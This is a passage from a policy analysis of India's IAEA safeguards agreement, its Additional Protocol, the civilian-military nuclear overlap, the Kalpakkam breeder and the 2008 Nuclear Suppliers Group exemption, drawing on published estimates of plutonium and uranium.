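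The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, according to a video shown at an IAEA symposium in November and reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also had nearly 1,400 cameras in place and checked more than 24,000 seals. These worldwide totals do not show India's share.

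Hiroshima for Peace reports that the IAEA counted eleven power reactors, three fuel plants and two storage sites under inspection in India at the end of 2022. India had listed twenty reactors by then. The IAEA's count is probably lower because it treated most pairs of reactors as one facility.

### Can India take a reactor back?

India added Narora 1 to the list on its own, but it needs the IAEA's agreement to remove it. Under paragraph 32, safeguards on a facility end only after India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. Shutting a reactor down isn't enough, and India listed Rajasthan 1 even though it had last run five years earlier. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the agency keeps applying safeguards to retired facilities everywhere until it has confirmed their decommissioning.

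The agreement as a whole is just as hard to leave. It has no expiry date and no clause that lets either side withdraw on notice. Paragraph 109 keeps it in force until safeguards have ended on every item, or until both sides agree to end it.

The preamble, however, describes reliable access to foreign fuel, and support for an Indian fuel reserve, as "an essential basis of India's concurrence". It then says that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign supplies fail. The agreement does not define these measures.

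India had wanted that phrase since the beginning. It appears in the Separation Plan of 2006 and again in Article 5.6 of the 123 Agreement with the United States. In both texts, India mentions the fuel assurances and corrective measures, then says it is taking them into account in promising permanent safeguards. India therefore read permanent inspection as its side of a bargain that foreign governments also had to keep. It had argued similarly in 1982 that its duties at Tarapur would end with the supply contract. Taken to its limit, India's reading would let it remove a reactor from inspection if foreign suppliers cut off the reactor's fuel.

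The United States needed the opposite reading because the Hyde Act allowed Bush to waive the rule on comprehensive safeguards only if India's agreement with the IAEA required safeguards "in perpetuity", in line with the agency's practice. The act cited GOV/1621 as an example of that practice. This 1973 board document links how long safeguards last to the use of the items they cover, and paragraph 29 of India's agreement also cites it. The administration also regarded its fuel assurances as political commitments, so in its view a broken assurance could hardly release India from a binding agreement.

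The IAEA's position was closer to the American one. In its 2008 note, the agency drew the board's attention to several provisions of the draft, including the umbrella arrangement and the rule for enrichment plants, but did not mention corrective measures. When the board met on 1 August 2008, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei described the agreement as having indefinite duration and ending only under its own terms, and the preamble as background. The board approved the text by consensus, so governments that interpreted it differently did not have to vote on which interpretation was correct.

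The text supports the position of the IAEA and the United States. A preamble can help to interpret a treaty's terms, but it does not normally create a right that those terms leave out. Paragraph 52(c) deals with supply failures by requiring India to report to the IAEA if a breach of its trade arrangements disrupts a listed plant. If the two sides had also meant a cut-off to release India from inspection, that paragraph was the obvious place to say so.

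"Corrective measures" can also reasonably mean steps that leave the inspectors in place, such as drawing on India's fuel reserve, buying fuel from another country, or running the reactor on Indian uranium. The last option would leave less uranium for the weapons programme, because Indian uranium comes under safeguards once it is in a listed reactor, as does any plutonium that forms in it.

India could also rely on the rule in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a country may sometimes leave a treaty when a fundamental change removes an "essential basis" of its consent. The safeguards agreement's preamble uses the same phrase, perhaps deliberately. India has not joined the convention, but courts treat this rule as part of general international law, and paragraph 10 preserves India's other rights under international law. However, the rule applies only to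 changes the parties did not foresee, and India can hardly call a fuel cut-off unforeseen when the preamble discusses it.

So India would probably lose the legal argument, but that would not get the inspectors back into Narora. India could turn them away from a reactor on its own territory, and what it would mainly lose is foreign fuel and trade. If most suppliers had already stopped selling to India, it would have much less to lose, and its best reason to keep the promise of permanence would be its trade with any that remained. The promise is therefore weakest in the situation for which India wanted corrective measures.

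Even so, India accepted stricter terms than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Each year the IAEA concludes that nuclear material under safeguards in those five states either stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn as their agreements permit. Its conclusion about India has no exception for withdrawals. For 2023, the agency reported that France, Russia and Britain had made no withdrawals from the facilities it had selected, but it did not say the same of China or the United States.

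### When something looks wrong

If inspectors at Narora count fewer used fuel bundles than the records show, they can ask India to clarify its reports. Paragraph 63 also allows an extra visit, called a special inspection, if a report suggests that one is desirable or an unforeseen event requires immediate action. The IAEA doesn't need its board's permission first, but explains its reasons to the board afterwards.

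A special inspection is still limited to items under the agreement. The missing fuel would remain covered wherever India had taken it, so in principle the IAEA could demand to inspect it. But the agreement gives inspectors no right to search unlisted plants for it. They could establish that something had left Narora but have no way to find out where it went.

Paragraph 106 gives India some protection by requiring the IAEA to give it an opportunity to clarify before drawing any conclusion about a question like this one. That is reasonable, since measurements have errors and most discrepancies are innocent. The paragraph sets no time limit, so India could use it to delay a finding. But India can't block a finding forever, because the IAEA has to wait only until India has had the opportunity to clarify, and need not accept the answer. India can also take a question of interpretation to the board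 and join the discussion there.

If the board finds that India has broken the agreement, paragraph 103 requires it to call on India to remedy the breach "forthwith". If India doesn't do so within a reasonable time, the board can use the penalties in Article XII of the agency's founding statute. It can cut off nuclear assistance or ask for the return of material and equipment supplied to India, and the agency can suspend India's rights as a member.

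The statute also requires the board to report a breach to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Under paragraph 103 of the agreement, the board makes "such reports as it deems appropriate", which sounds more flexible, but the same paragraph refers back to the statute. In a serious case, members would probably argue about this wording. They would also be judging a country that usually has a seat on the board and is a large customer of some other members. None of the penalties would reopen a plant to inspectors. As with the permanence of safeguards, most of the pressure on India would have to come from its suppliers.

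### India's Additional Protocol

In July 2005 India had also promised an Additional Protocol for its civilian facilities. In September 2008, the month of the NSG's decision, it sent the IAEA a list of the parts of the standard protocol it would accept and asked the agency to draft a text from that list. The board approved the resulting text on 3 March 2009. Crail's *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol* compared it with the 1997 standard model and found most of the important provisions missing.

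| Subject | Standard protocol | India's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exports | The state reports them | India reports them |
| Nuclear imports | The state reports them | No reports |
| Research on the nuclear fuel cycle | The state reports it | No reports |
| Uranium mining | The state reports it | No reports |
| Visits to undeclared places | Possible, under the rules on "complementary access" | None |
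| Environmental sampling | Allowed on those visits | None |
| Nuclear work outside safeguards | No general exemption | The protocol must not hinder or interfere with it |

The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts 30 reporting duties in the standard protocol and found only one new duty in India's. India must report exports of more than 10 tons of uranium or 20 tons of thorium a year to countries without nuclear weapons. Crail describes the duty more broadly, as covering nuclear-related exports. Either way, India had too little uranium for its own reactors when it agreed to this, so it was unlikely to have much to report.

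India did have a reason to leave some of the provisions out. The model protocol helps the IAEA find secret nuclear work in countries that have promised not to do any, and India has made no such promise. This is a good argument against visits to military sites but a poor one against sampling at the listed plants, where India has promised peaceful use and surface dust might show that someone had handled unrecorded material. It also doesn't explain why India should not report its civilian research or its imports.

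The United States' protocol, by contrast, keeps most of the standard provisions but allows the government to refuse access that would reveal activities of direct national security significance. American officials have to invoke that exception to turn down an inspector's request for access, whereas Indian officials never face such a request because their protocol gives inspectors no right of access.

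Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador to the IAEA, reported in a 2009 cable, published by WikiLeaks and quoted by the panel, that India's draft "does not even go as far as" those of Russia and China, the weakest among the five. He wrote that the agency's safeguards and legal staff feared it would set a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil. The concern about Brazil was more serious for the NPT, because Brazil is a member with comprehensive safeguards and its own enrichment programme. Brazil still had no Additional Protocol at the end of 2023, though not necessarily because of India's example.

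American law required only "substantial progress" on a protocol before trade could begin, so India was in no hurry to finish it. Ratification stalled in the last years of Manmohan Singh's government, according to World Nuclear News' *India's Additional Protocol comes into force* (2014). The protocol took effect in July 2014, two months after a new government came to power.

The export reports may still help the IAEA inspect other countries, and India's protocol is more useful for checking India's customers than for checking India. If India sold 15 tons of uranium to an NPT member, the agency could check whether the buyer had declared it. The IAEA uses the protocols of the five nuclear-weapon states partly in this way, to strengthen its conclusions about countries under comprehensive safeguards.

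### What the IAEA concludes about India

For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the nuclear material, facilities and other items in India "to which safeguards had been applied remained in peaceful activities". It reached the same conclusion for 2023 because it had seen no indication that anyone had diverted the material or misused the facilities. To make such a finding, the agency evaluates its inspection results along with what it knows about each plant's design and operation.

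The safeguards are useful because inspectors with access at all times would have a fair chance of noticing if India were secretly taking plutonium from Narora for bombs. The IAEA has reported no sign of this.

The same sentence covers Israel and Pakistan. Of the three, only India has an Additional Protocol, but its version leaves out the measures that would help the agency look for undeclared nuclear work, so the agency can conclude no more about India than about the other two.

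For many countries, the IAEA works out how each could obtain material for a bomb and designs its inspections around those routes. By the end of 2023, it had such plans for 135 states with comprehensive safeguards and for two of the five nuclear-weapon states. It mentioned no plan for India, where the easiest route would run through plants that inspectors are not allowed to enter.

The annual conclusion therefore does not show how much plutonium or enriched uranium India makes outside safeguards, or whether the amount is rising. The IAEA could have published the same sentence even if India had doubled its production of weapons plutonium at the Dhruva reactor in 2024.

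## Where civilian and military material can still mix

In their 2016 paper, Robertson and Carlson found that India has three streams of nuclear plants, although the Separation Plan of 2006 suggests only two, civilian plants that inspectors visit and military plants that they don't. Reactors such as Narora 1 are civilian and under safeguards. Dhruva, which makes plutonium for bombs, is military. The third stream, which Robertson and Carlson call "civilian unsafeguarded", does civilian work but is closed to inspectors. It includes the breeder at Kalpakkam and the eight power reactors India kept out of safeguards.

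A reactor in this position supplies the grid and also makes plutonium that India may use as it likes. Robertson and Carlson expected the overlap between civilian and military work to grow as India built more reactors and more enrichment and reprocessing plants. Some of the overlap comes from provisions of the safeguards agreement that let material move in and out of inspection. The rest comes from the uranium market, because each ton India imports for an inspected reactor frees a ton of its own uranium for other uses.

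### Plants that inspectors enter only some of the time

Under paragraph 11(f) of the agreement, an unlisted plant that handles fuel from a listed reactor is under safeguards only while it holds that fuel. India decides whether to send the fuel there.

Under paragraph 84, India and the IAEA may agree on a procedure for a reprocessing plant that holds both inspected and uninspected fuel. At first the inspectors watch only the pool where the used fuel is stored. When the operator moves inspected fuel into the plant, the inspectors follow it and measure it separately if they can. If they can't, safeguards apply to the whole campaign, which is the period between one wash-out of the equipment and the next. When the campaign ends, India and the IAEA choose which part of the combined plutonium will stay under safeguards, allowing for normal losses. Safeguards on the plant stop once no inspected material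 is left there.

Paragraph 94 makes almost the same arrangement for plants that convert nuclear material or turn it into fuel.

Stealing inspected plutonium would not be easy under these rules, because inspectors know roughly how much went into the plant and can check how much came out. But they never learn how much plutonium the plant separates between campaigns, and the operator always knows when they will be there.

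India's reprocessing plant at Tarapur, for example, was under safeguards when it handled fuel from the first two Rajasthan reactors, according to *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006). India now has about 0.4 tons of separated plutonium under safeguards, according to an estimate in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which includes *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

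### Swaps and partial exemptions

Paragraph 30(d) of the IAEA agreement lets India take material out of safeguards if it puts in a substitute and the IAEA agrees. To remove 10 kilograms of plutonium, for example, India would have to offer other plutonium that was not already under safeguards. The substitute would need at least the same weight of fissionable isotopes (the kinds of atom that split readily), in a similar or higher concentration.

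A swap like this leaves as much plutonium under safeguards as before, so it doesn't let India build more bombs. It matters more to the countries that sell India uranium, because plutonium made from Canadian or Kazakh uranium could legally leave safeguards if Indian plutonium took its place. A supplier that had promised its voters never to help India's weapons programme would then have to defend the exchange.

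Paragraph 27 of the safeguards agreement lets India take plutonium in used fuel out of safeguards for up to six months while it reprocesses the fuel. In return, India must deposit uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent, containing as much uranium-235 by weight as the plutonium removed. This bomb-grade uranium in effect serves as security.

Paragraph 25 covers an unlisted reactor that burns some fuel under safeguards. Plutonium made with the help of such fuel normally comes under safeguards too, but there is an exemption that depends on a ratio:

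r = fissionable isotopes in the safeguarded fuel ÷ all fissionable isotopes in the reactor

If less than 30 percent of the fissionable isotopes in a reactor come from safeguarded fuel, only that percentage of the new plutonium comes under safeguards. At 30 percent or more, all of it does. For example, a closed 220-megawatt reactor can make about 117 kilograms of plutonium a year. If safeguarded fuel supplied a fifth of its fissionable isotopes, about 23 kilograms would come under safeguards and 94 would not.

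| Share of fissionable isotopes from safeguarded fuel | Plutonium under safeguards (kg a year) | Plutonium outside safeguards (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 105 |
| 20% | 23 | 94 |
| 29% | 34 | 83 |
| 30% | 117 | 0 |

If the reactor ran on Indian fuel alone, all 117 kilograms of plutonium would stay outside safeguards, so the exemption does not add to India's uninspected plutonium at this reactor. It would let India save some of its own uranium. The division is roughly fair below 30 per cent, because the safeguarded fuel contributes a fifth of the reactor's output and inspectors track a fifth of the plutonium. But India would have a good reason to stay just under the threshold, since crossing it would reduce its uninspected plutonium by 83 kilograms a year.

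The rule would also be awkward to apply at a heavy-water reactor, because the ratio must be recalculated whenever the fuel loading changes. By Mian and colleagues' figures, such a reactor takes in about eight new fuel bundles a day.

The breeder is more worrying because it would normally use plutonium from other reactors, including listed ones. If plutonium under safeguards supplied a quarter of the fissionable isotopes in the breeder, three-quarters of the plutonium it made would still be outside safeguards, and much of that would be weapons-grade. The safeguards agreement would permit this, though a supplier could forbid it in its own contract with India.

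The IAEA took most of these provisions from its 1968 rules. They matter less in a country that has no weapons programme in which to use the exempted material. Outsiders can't tell whether India has used paragraph 25 or 30(d) since 2009, because the agency keeps the details of its work in India confidential.

Robertson and Carlson proposed that India give up the options that let safeguarded items help to produce uninspected material. India would lose very little by doing so if it has no plans to use them. They also wanted continuous safeguards on the most sensitive parts of the nuclear power industry. This would be a much bigger change for India, since plants that now serve both the civilian and military programmes would have to stop their military work, and India would need to build replacements.

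### The uranium that imports set free

Imported uranium can help a weapons programme without anyone breaking or even stretching a rule. India can burn foreign uranium in the listed reactors and keep its own for those closed to inspectors, as K. Subrahmanyam had recommended.

Mian and colleagues, four researchers based in the United States, Pakistan and India, tried to calculate how much plutonium this could yield. Their estimate depends on how long fuel stays in a reactor. Engineers measure this as burn-up, the heat that each ton of fuel gives before the operator removes it:

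uranium needed in a year = heat produced in a year ÷ burn-up

A 220-megawatt Indian reactor turns about 29 per cent of its heat into electricity. At 80 per cent of capacity, it produces about 221,500 megawatt-days of heat a year. Producing weapons-grade plutonium requires a low burn-up, so generating the same heat takes much more uranium.

| One 220-megawatt reactor | Run for electricity | Run for weapons-grade plutonium |
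|---|---|---|
| Burn-up (megawatt-days per ton) | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Uranium needed (tons a year) | 32 | 222 |
| Plutonium in each ton of used fuel (kg) | about 3.8 | about 0.9 |
| Plutonium produced (kg a year) | about 120, reactor-grade | about 200, weapons-grade |

Running one reactor this way would take an extra 190 tons of uranium a year, when India was mining a total of less than 300 tons a year. The researchers therefore compared how much uranium India would need from its own mines with and without imports, assuming new mines at Nalgonda in southern India opened as planned.

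| Indian uranium, tons a year | Without imports | With imports for the inspected reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Needed, once the reactors under construction were running | about 615 | about 380 |
| Mined, if Nalgonda opened | 450–500 | 450–500 |
| Balance | short by 115–165 | 70–120 to spare |

The spare uranium would yield about 0.9 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium per ton, or 60 to 100 kilograms a year. That is enough for 12 to 20 warheads, assuming 5 kilograms each, as Mian and colleagues did.

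The uranium India had recovered from the spent fuel of its weapons reactors still contained 0.61 per cent uranium-235, so India could reuse it as fuel. Filling a quarter of each core with it in the seven other reactors closed to inspection would save 61 tons of uranium a year. This would reduce the extra uranium needed to convert one reactor completely from 190 tons to about 130.

There were practical obstacles. Refuelling machines would have to work seven times as fast as usual, and India's reprocessing plants would have to handle far more fuel.

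According to the same study, the Separation Plan brought one real reduction. It would cut the reactor-grade plutonium made outside safeguards by 43 per cent, from 2,200 kilograms a year at 16 reactors to 1,250 at the eight that India excluded. The reduction came slowly because India opened the other reactors to inspection in stages, and the study projected that six of them would make another 4,300 kilograms before inspectors arrived. Reactor-grade plutonium is harder to use in a bomb than weapons-grade plutonium because it contains more plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that can set the bomb off too early and ruin most of the explosion. Plutonium-240 makes up more than 22 per cent of the plutonium in normal Indian used fuel, compared with about 5 per cent of weapons-grade plutonium.

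A July 2006 draft, *Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal*, concluded that the deal would let India raise its plutonium production from about seven weapons' worth a year to 40 or 50. More than half of that plutonium would come from the breeder. The published article, however, noted that the breeder would have stayed outside safeguards even without the deal, and that only the plutonium made possible by imported uranium was a direct result. So the deal itself accounted for at most 12 to 20 weapons a year, and only if India chose to make them.

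### Tellis's reply

Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, rejected even that. In *Atoms for War?* (2006), he argued against the warnings' assumptions that India wanted the biggest arsenal it could build and that a lack of uranium had been stopping it.

Tellis estimated India's uranium reserves at 78,000 tons. He considered a very large weapons effort in which all eight excluded reactors used a quarter of their cores to make weapons-grade plutonium for the rest of their working lives. They would produce between 12,135 and 13,370 kilograms, enough for more than 2,000 weapons at 6 kilograms each. Fuelling every Indian reactor at the same time, civilian and military, would take between 26,381 and 35,690 tons of uranium, less than half the reserves. He concluded that imports would make no real difference and that the shortage was a temporary problem with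 mines and mills.

Tellis's arithmetic is sound, but he counted all the ore in the ground over several decades, while Mian and colleagues counted the uranium that Indian mills could produce each year. A country can have plenty of ore and still produce too little uranium each year. Mian and colleagues gave a higher figure for reserves than Tellis did, 96,500 tons, and agreed that new mines might end the shortage. They disagreed with him about how quickly India could open mines that local people and state governments were resisting. If India could soon mine more than 615 tons a year, it would not need the uranium that imports freed. Otherwise, imports would ease a shortage for years.

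Tellis was right that India had a lot of uranium. India reported reserves of 425,570 tons of uranium oxide in December 2024, up from 84,600 tons in 2005, according to South Asian Voices (2026), a site that publishes analysis of the region's security. But the ore is low-grade, and India still imports uranium.

Tellis noted that India was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, far less than it could have, and took this as a sign that it was in no hurry. Low output can also mean that the plants work badly, so the figure is weaker evidence than he thought. The uranium shortage is better evidence. India kept its two weapons reactors fully fuelled and let the power stations run short, so uranium did not limit the weapons reactors' output. If the government had badly wanted more plutonium, it could have given up more electricity to get it. But uranium imports reduced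 how much electricity it would have to give up, and a government that would not accept blackouts for the sake of more bombs might still make more bombs once doing so no longer reduced its electricity supply.

### What happened to the arsenal

The predictions can now be compared with nearly twenty years of estimates. Mian and colleagues gave or cited the earlier figures below in 2006. The recent ones come from SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, whose plutonium estimate draws on the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Enrichment capacity is given in separative work units, which measure the effort needed to enrich uranium.

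| | Earlier estimate | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Indian warheads | 40–50 (2006) | about 190 (January 2026) |
| Indian plutonium for weapons | about 500 kg (2006) | 730 kg, give or take 170 (start of 2025) |
| Indian enrichment capacity a year | about 4,000 units (2005) | 17,000–31,000 units (2025) |
| Pakistani warheads | 24–48 (2001) | about 170 (January 2026) |

The plutonium figures show no sign of the surge critics feared. Mian and colleagues expected CIRUS to add 45 kilograms before it closed and Dhruva to add 20 to 25 kilograms a year. At those rates, the two reactors alone should have brought the stock to more than 900 kilograms by 2025, above the top of the recent range. If India had also made 60 to 100 kilograms a year in a power reactor since 2014, the total would be well over 1,500 kilograms.

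The estimate can't rule out such production, however, because nobody has measured India's plutonium. Analysts work from what they know about each reactor, and they have to decide which reactors to count. SIPRI's table lists another 11 tons of separated plutonium from India's power reactors as not directly available for weapons, because India means to use it as breeder fuel. The margin of error on those 11 tons is 6 tons, about eight times the estimated weapons stock. India could have moved several hundred kilograms from one stock to the other without outsiders being able to tell.

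India's estimated 190 warheads may contain more than 730 kilograms of plutonium. That amount would provide about 3.8 kilograms per warhead, while Mian and colleagues assumed 5 and Tellis 6. At 5 kilograms each, 190 warheads would need 950 kilograms. Indian designs may use less plutonium than they assumed, India may have fewer warheads, or some of the plutonium may come from elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015), an American research group, thought that power reactors had supplied a smaller part of the plutonium in India's weapons. Kristensen and Korda base their warhead numbers largely on India's missiles, aircraft and submarines, so the numbers could be too high or too low.

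Even with a perfect count, it would be hard to tell what the deal caused. India's arsenal has roughly quadrupled since 2006, but its plutonium stock has grown by only about half, so much of the increase probably came from building warheads out of plutonium India already had. India has also been adding longer-range missiles aimed at China, which it would have had reason to do without the deal. Pakistan's arsenal grew by a similar amount without such a deal, which weakens the case that imported uranium drove India's growth. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Pakistan may have built more weapons partly in response to India's deal. In 2006 the council that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons warned that the agreement would let India make significant quantities of weapons material, and said that Pakistan would meet its own needs for deterrence.

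Reprocessing may have limited India's bomb-making more than uranium supply did, because extra uranium yields no bombs until plutonium is separated from the used fuel. In 2006 India planned to be able to reprocess 850 tons of used fuel a year by 2014. SIPRI's yearbook lists four plants with a combined capacity of 350 tons a year, and real output is often a small fraction of capacity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Estimating India's nuclear weapons-producing capacity* reports that India has had trouble keeping its plants running steadily.

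Enrichment has grown much faster than plutonium production, but it received little attention in the 2006 debate. The plant near Mysore has at least four times the capacity it had then. India used about 10 tons of natural uranium a year for enrichment, by Mian and colleagues' figures. If its needs have risen in line with capacity, they are now between 40 and 80 tons, which would absorb much of the uranium that the researchers expected imports to free. The enrichment seems to be mainly for nuclear submarine fuel. Those submarines can carry nuclear missiles, so freed uranium may have helped India's nuclear forces without adding any warheads.

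On the evidence so far, Tellis judged India's behaviour more accurately than his critics did. But Mian and colleagues had described what India would be able to do, and the largest item on their list, the breeder reactor, did not start up until 2026.

### The breeder starts up

The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam reached first criticality on 6 April 2026, sixteen years later than planned. Its cost had risen from 34.92 billion rupees to 81.81 billion, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026).

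The reactor is outside IAEA safeguards, as India had insisted in 2006, and South Asian Voices still described it that way in June. First criticality takes place at very low power, and the Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026) gave no date for full power. The World Nuclear Association did not include the breeder in its count of operable Indian reactors on 1 October, which suggests it was not yet supplying the grid. The amount of plutonium it makes depends on its power, so it has probably made very little.

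At 80 per cent of full power, Mian and colleagues estimated, it would make about 135 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. They started from the breeding ratio, which is the amount of fissionable material a reactor makes for each kilogram it uses up. For the whole reactor they took a ratio of 1.05. Of that, they assigned 0.68 to the core and the remaining 0.37 to the blanket of uranium-238 around it. Their result implies that the reactor uses up about 365 kilograms a year:

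plutonium made in the blanket = 365 × (1.05 − 0.68) ≈ 135 kilograms

The least certain number in this calculation is the core's ratio of 0.68, which was chosen by comparison with breeders in other countries. The blanket would make 109 kilograms if the ratio were 0.75, and 164 kilograms if it were 0.60.

With a breeding ratio of 1.05, the reactor gains only about 18 kilograms of plutonium a year overall. Its military value lies in the quality of the plutonium it makes. The core can burn reactor-grade plutonium from ordinary power stations, which is awkward to use in bombs, while the blanket produces weapons-grade plutonium, which is ideal for them. India would have to keep topping up the core, but it would need only a little more plutonium each year than one 220-megawatt reactor makes, and the closed reactors make ten times that.

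South Asian Voices put the output at 140 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 35 warheads at 4 kilograms each. It also reported Pakistani fears that five such breeders could one day supply 175 warheads a year. The higher figure is a worst case because it assumes that all five are built, run well and send all the plutonium from their blankets to the weapons programme.

India could also use the plutonium to start new breeder reactors. Mian and colleagues estimated that each would need about 4 tons, because the reactor needs a second load of fuel while the first cools before reprocessing. The two further breeders that India has approved for early work would therefore take about 8 of its 11 tons. A government serious about building a fleet of breeders would have little plutonium to spare and would want the blanket plutonium for fuel.

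India has to separate the plutonium from the breeder's used fuel before using it in new reactor fuel or warheads. The plant meant to do this was due in 2014, and India now expects it to open in December 2029. Unless another plant can do the work, the breeder will add nothing to the arsenal before then. India has not offered the new plant for inspection either, so outsiders will have no direct way to tell how India uses the plutonium.

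## The suppliers' exemption, what India gained, and who else wanted it

India's safeguards agreement let it open reactors to inspectors, but India could not buy uranium for most of them until the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made an exception to its 1992 rule. The group's 45 governments agreed to the exception in Vienna on 6 September 2008. They acted by consensus, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), so any one of them could have blocked it. At least half a dozen had serious objections, but India still got nearly everything it wanted.

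### What the suppliers agreed to

The exemption, printed in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, frees only India from the group's requirement for comprehensive safeguards. Members may sell India reactors, nuclear fuel and similar items for peaceful use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. At each annual meeting, members must tell one another which sales they have approved. The group's chairman consults India about changes to the guidelines, but India has no vote on them.

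The text lists seven steps that India had "voluntarily taken", including the Separation Plan, the safeguards agreement, the promise of an Additional Protocol and the moratorium on nuclear tests. India had promised nearly all of this in July 2005.

The exemption has no expiry date and no clause ending the trade if India conducts another nuclear test. The group must meet and consult if any member thinks circumstances call for it. The exemption doesn't ban sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology, but refers to the existing guidelines, which ask members to "exercise restraint" in selling such technology to anybody.

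### The objectors

The group first discussed an American draft on 21 and 22 August and failed to agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were working together to amend it. In their very polite opening statement, published by Varadarajan (2008) in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*, the six acknowledged India's need for energy and said that none of their amendments should get in the way of peaceful cooperation. Members proposed around 50 amendments in all, according to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008), a statement by New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff. New Zealand had already given up asking India to join the NPT or the CTBT.

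Goff had told the American ambassador on 20 August what New Zealand wanted. The embassy's confidential cable, later leaked and reprinted as Scoop's *New Zealand has Conditions for Us-India Deal* (2008), lists five demands, which the table compares with the final text.

| New Zealand's demand | What the exemption contains |
|---|---|
| Every supplier stops trading if India tests | A meeting, if any member asks for one |
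| No supply without an Additional Protocol | A note that India has committed itself to one |
| Limits on enrichment and reprocessing sales | The existing guideline on restraint |
| A review, perhaps every two years | Regular reports on sales and consultations, but no set review of the exemption itself |
| Return of fuel and equipment to all suppliers if India ends safeguards | No specific provision |

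The first demand would have extended to all suppliers the rule that the Hyde Act already imposed on American companies. Goff expected Washington to sympathise, since he suspected that France and Russia would otherwise put sales first. But India insisted on a "clean" exemption, and the American ambassador had warned Goff that India might drop the deal if the group asked too much. The Bush administration therefore spent the next two weeks persuading other countries not to adopt conditions that American law already imposed.

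### How the last four gave way

On 5 September, with the second meeting deadlocked, India's foreign minister issued the *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008). In it, he repeated India's commitment to the test moratorium and its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and said that India would "not be the source of proliferation of sensitive technologies". None of these policies was new, and India could still change them because the statement was not a treaty.

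The statement nevertheless gave the objectors something to cite. *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008), the fullest account of the meeting, reports that one European diplomat called the statement the turning point. India refused to let the group make it part of the decision. As a compromise, the group described the exemption as "based on" India's commitments, "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008". Argentina and Brazil then had the words "without prejudice to national positions thereon" added. They wanted to protect their own enrichment plans from any new restriction, but the phrase also pleased Indian officials, who thought it weakened the link between India's promises and the exemption.

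India accepted a final draft shortly before 11:30 on the Friday night, but Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China still did not. An Indian official told Varadarajan that these countries would remain a problem as a group, but that none of them "wanted to be the last man standing". The United States and India lobbied them one at a time. Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, made at least two dozen calls in two days, according to *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*, a news report from that weekend. Lewis (2008), who founded the blog Arms Control Wonk, wrote that Bush apparently had to appeal to President Hu Jintao before China would agree. China was the first of the four to agree, and New Zealand was the last.

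The Irish government later said it had joined the consensus reluctantly, once a very large majority was moving towards the exemption, including several countries that usually shared its views on disarmament. The Irish Times' *Ireland's 'David' succumbs to nuclear 'Goliaths'* reports that the support of the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, also influenced the Irish government. Goff said India's statement had met New Zealand's concerns "to a significant degree", according to Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008).

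Several governments formally stated their own interpretations of the decision. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India conducted a nuclear test, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. Members also assured one another that none currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment.

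These statements would carry some political weight after a test, but they can't cut off India's supply. Because the group decides by consensus, a single country could keep the ban in place before 6 September, whereas now a single friendly supplier can stop the group from restoring it. Each country may still stop its own sales, and many probably would, but India needs only one or two to keep selling.

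### Uranium arrived quickly

India imported no uranium in 2007 or 2008. In 2009 it received 300 tons from France and 178 tons from Russia, according to an Indian government reply to Parliament. Other replies list the contracts and some later deliveries.

| Supplier | Contract or delivery |
|---|---|
| Areva, France | 300 tons, a single purchase agreed in 2008 |
| TVEL, Russia | 2,000 tons of natural uranium pellets, at 200–400 tons a year, and 58 tons of enriched pellets |
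| Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan | 2,100 tons, agreed in 2009; another 1,000 tons delivered in 2020–21 |
| Cameco, Canada | 1,000 tons delivered in 2020–21 |
| Navoiyuran, Uzbekistan | 1,100 tons by 2026, of which 600 had arrived by March 2025 |

By March 2025 India had imported 18,842.6 tons of uranium for its inspected reactors, according to a minister's reply to Parliament reported in Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. That is about 1,100 tons a year, compared with the 300 or so that India's own mines were producing when the suppliers met. The government also keeps a reserve of imported uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates*. India had asked Washington for help with such a reserve in 2007 and eventually filled it by buying from several sellers.

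The effect on electricity was large, although some official figures overstate it. The fleet ran at only about 50 per cent of capacity in 2008–09, according to the Government of India's *Non-Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2009). Eleven of the 17 reactors were short of Indian uranium, while the three running on imported fuel were at full output. One official series shows the fleet average rising from 51.1 per cent in 2009–10 to 76.9 per cent in 2011–12. Another official source puts the 2009–10 figure at 61 per cent, which would make the improvement much smaller.

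Reactors that still burned Indian uranium recovered too. The table draws on that reply and on the Government of India's *Capacity of Atomic Plants* (2012). All five reactors were closed to inspectors at the time.

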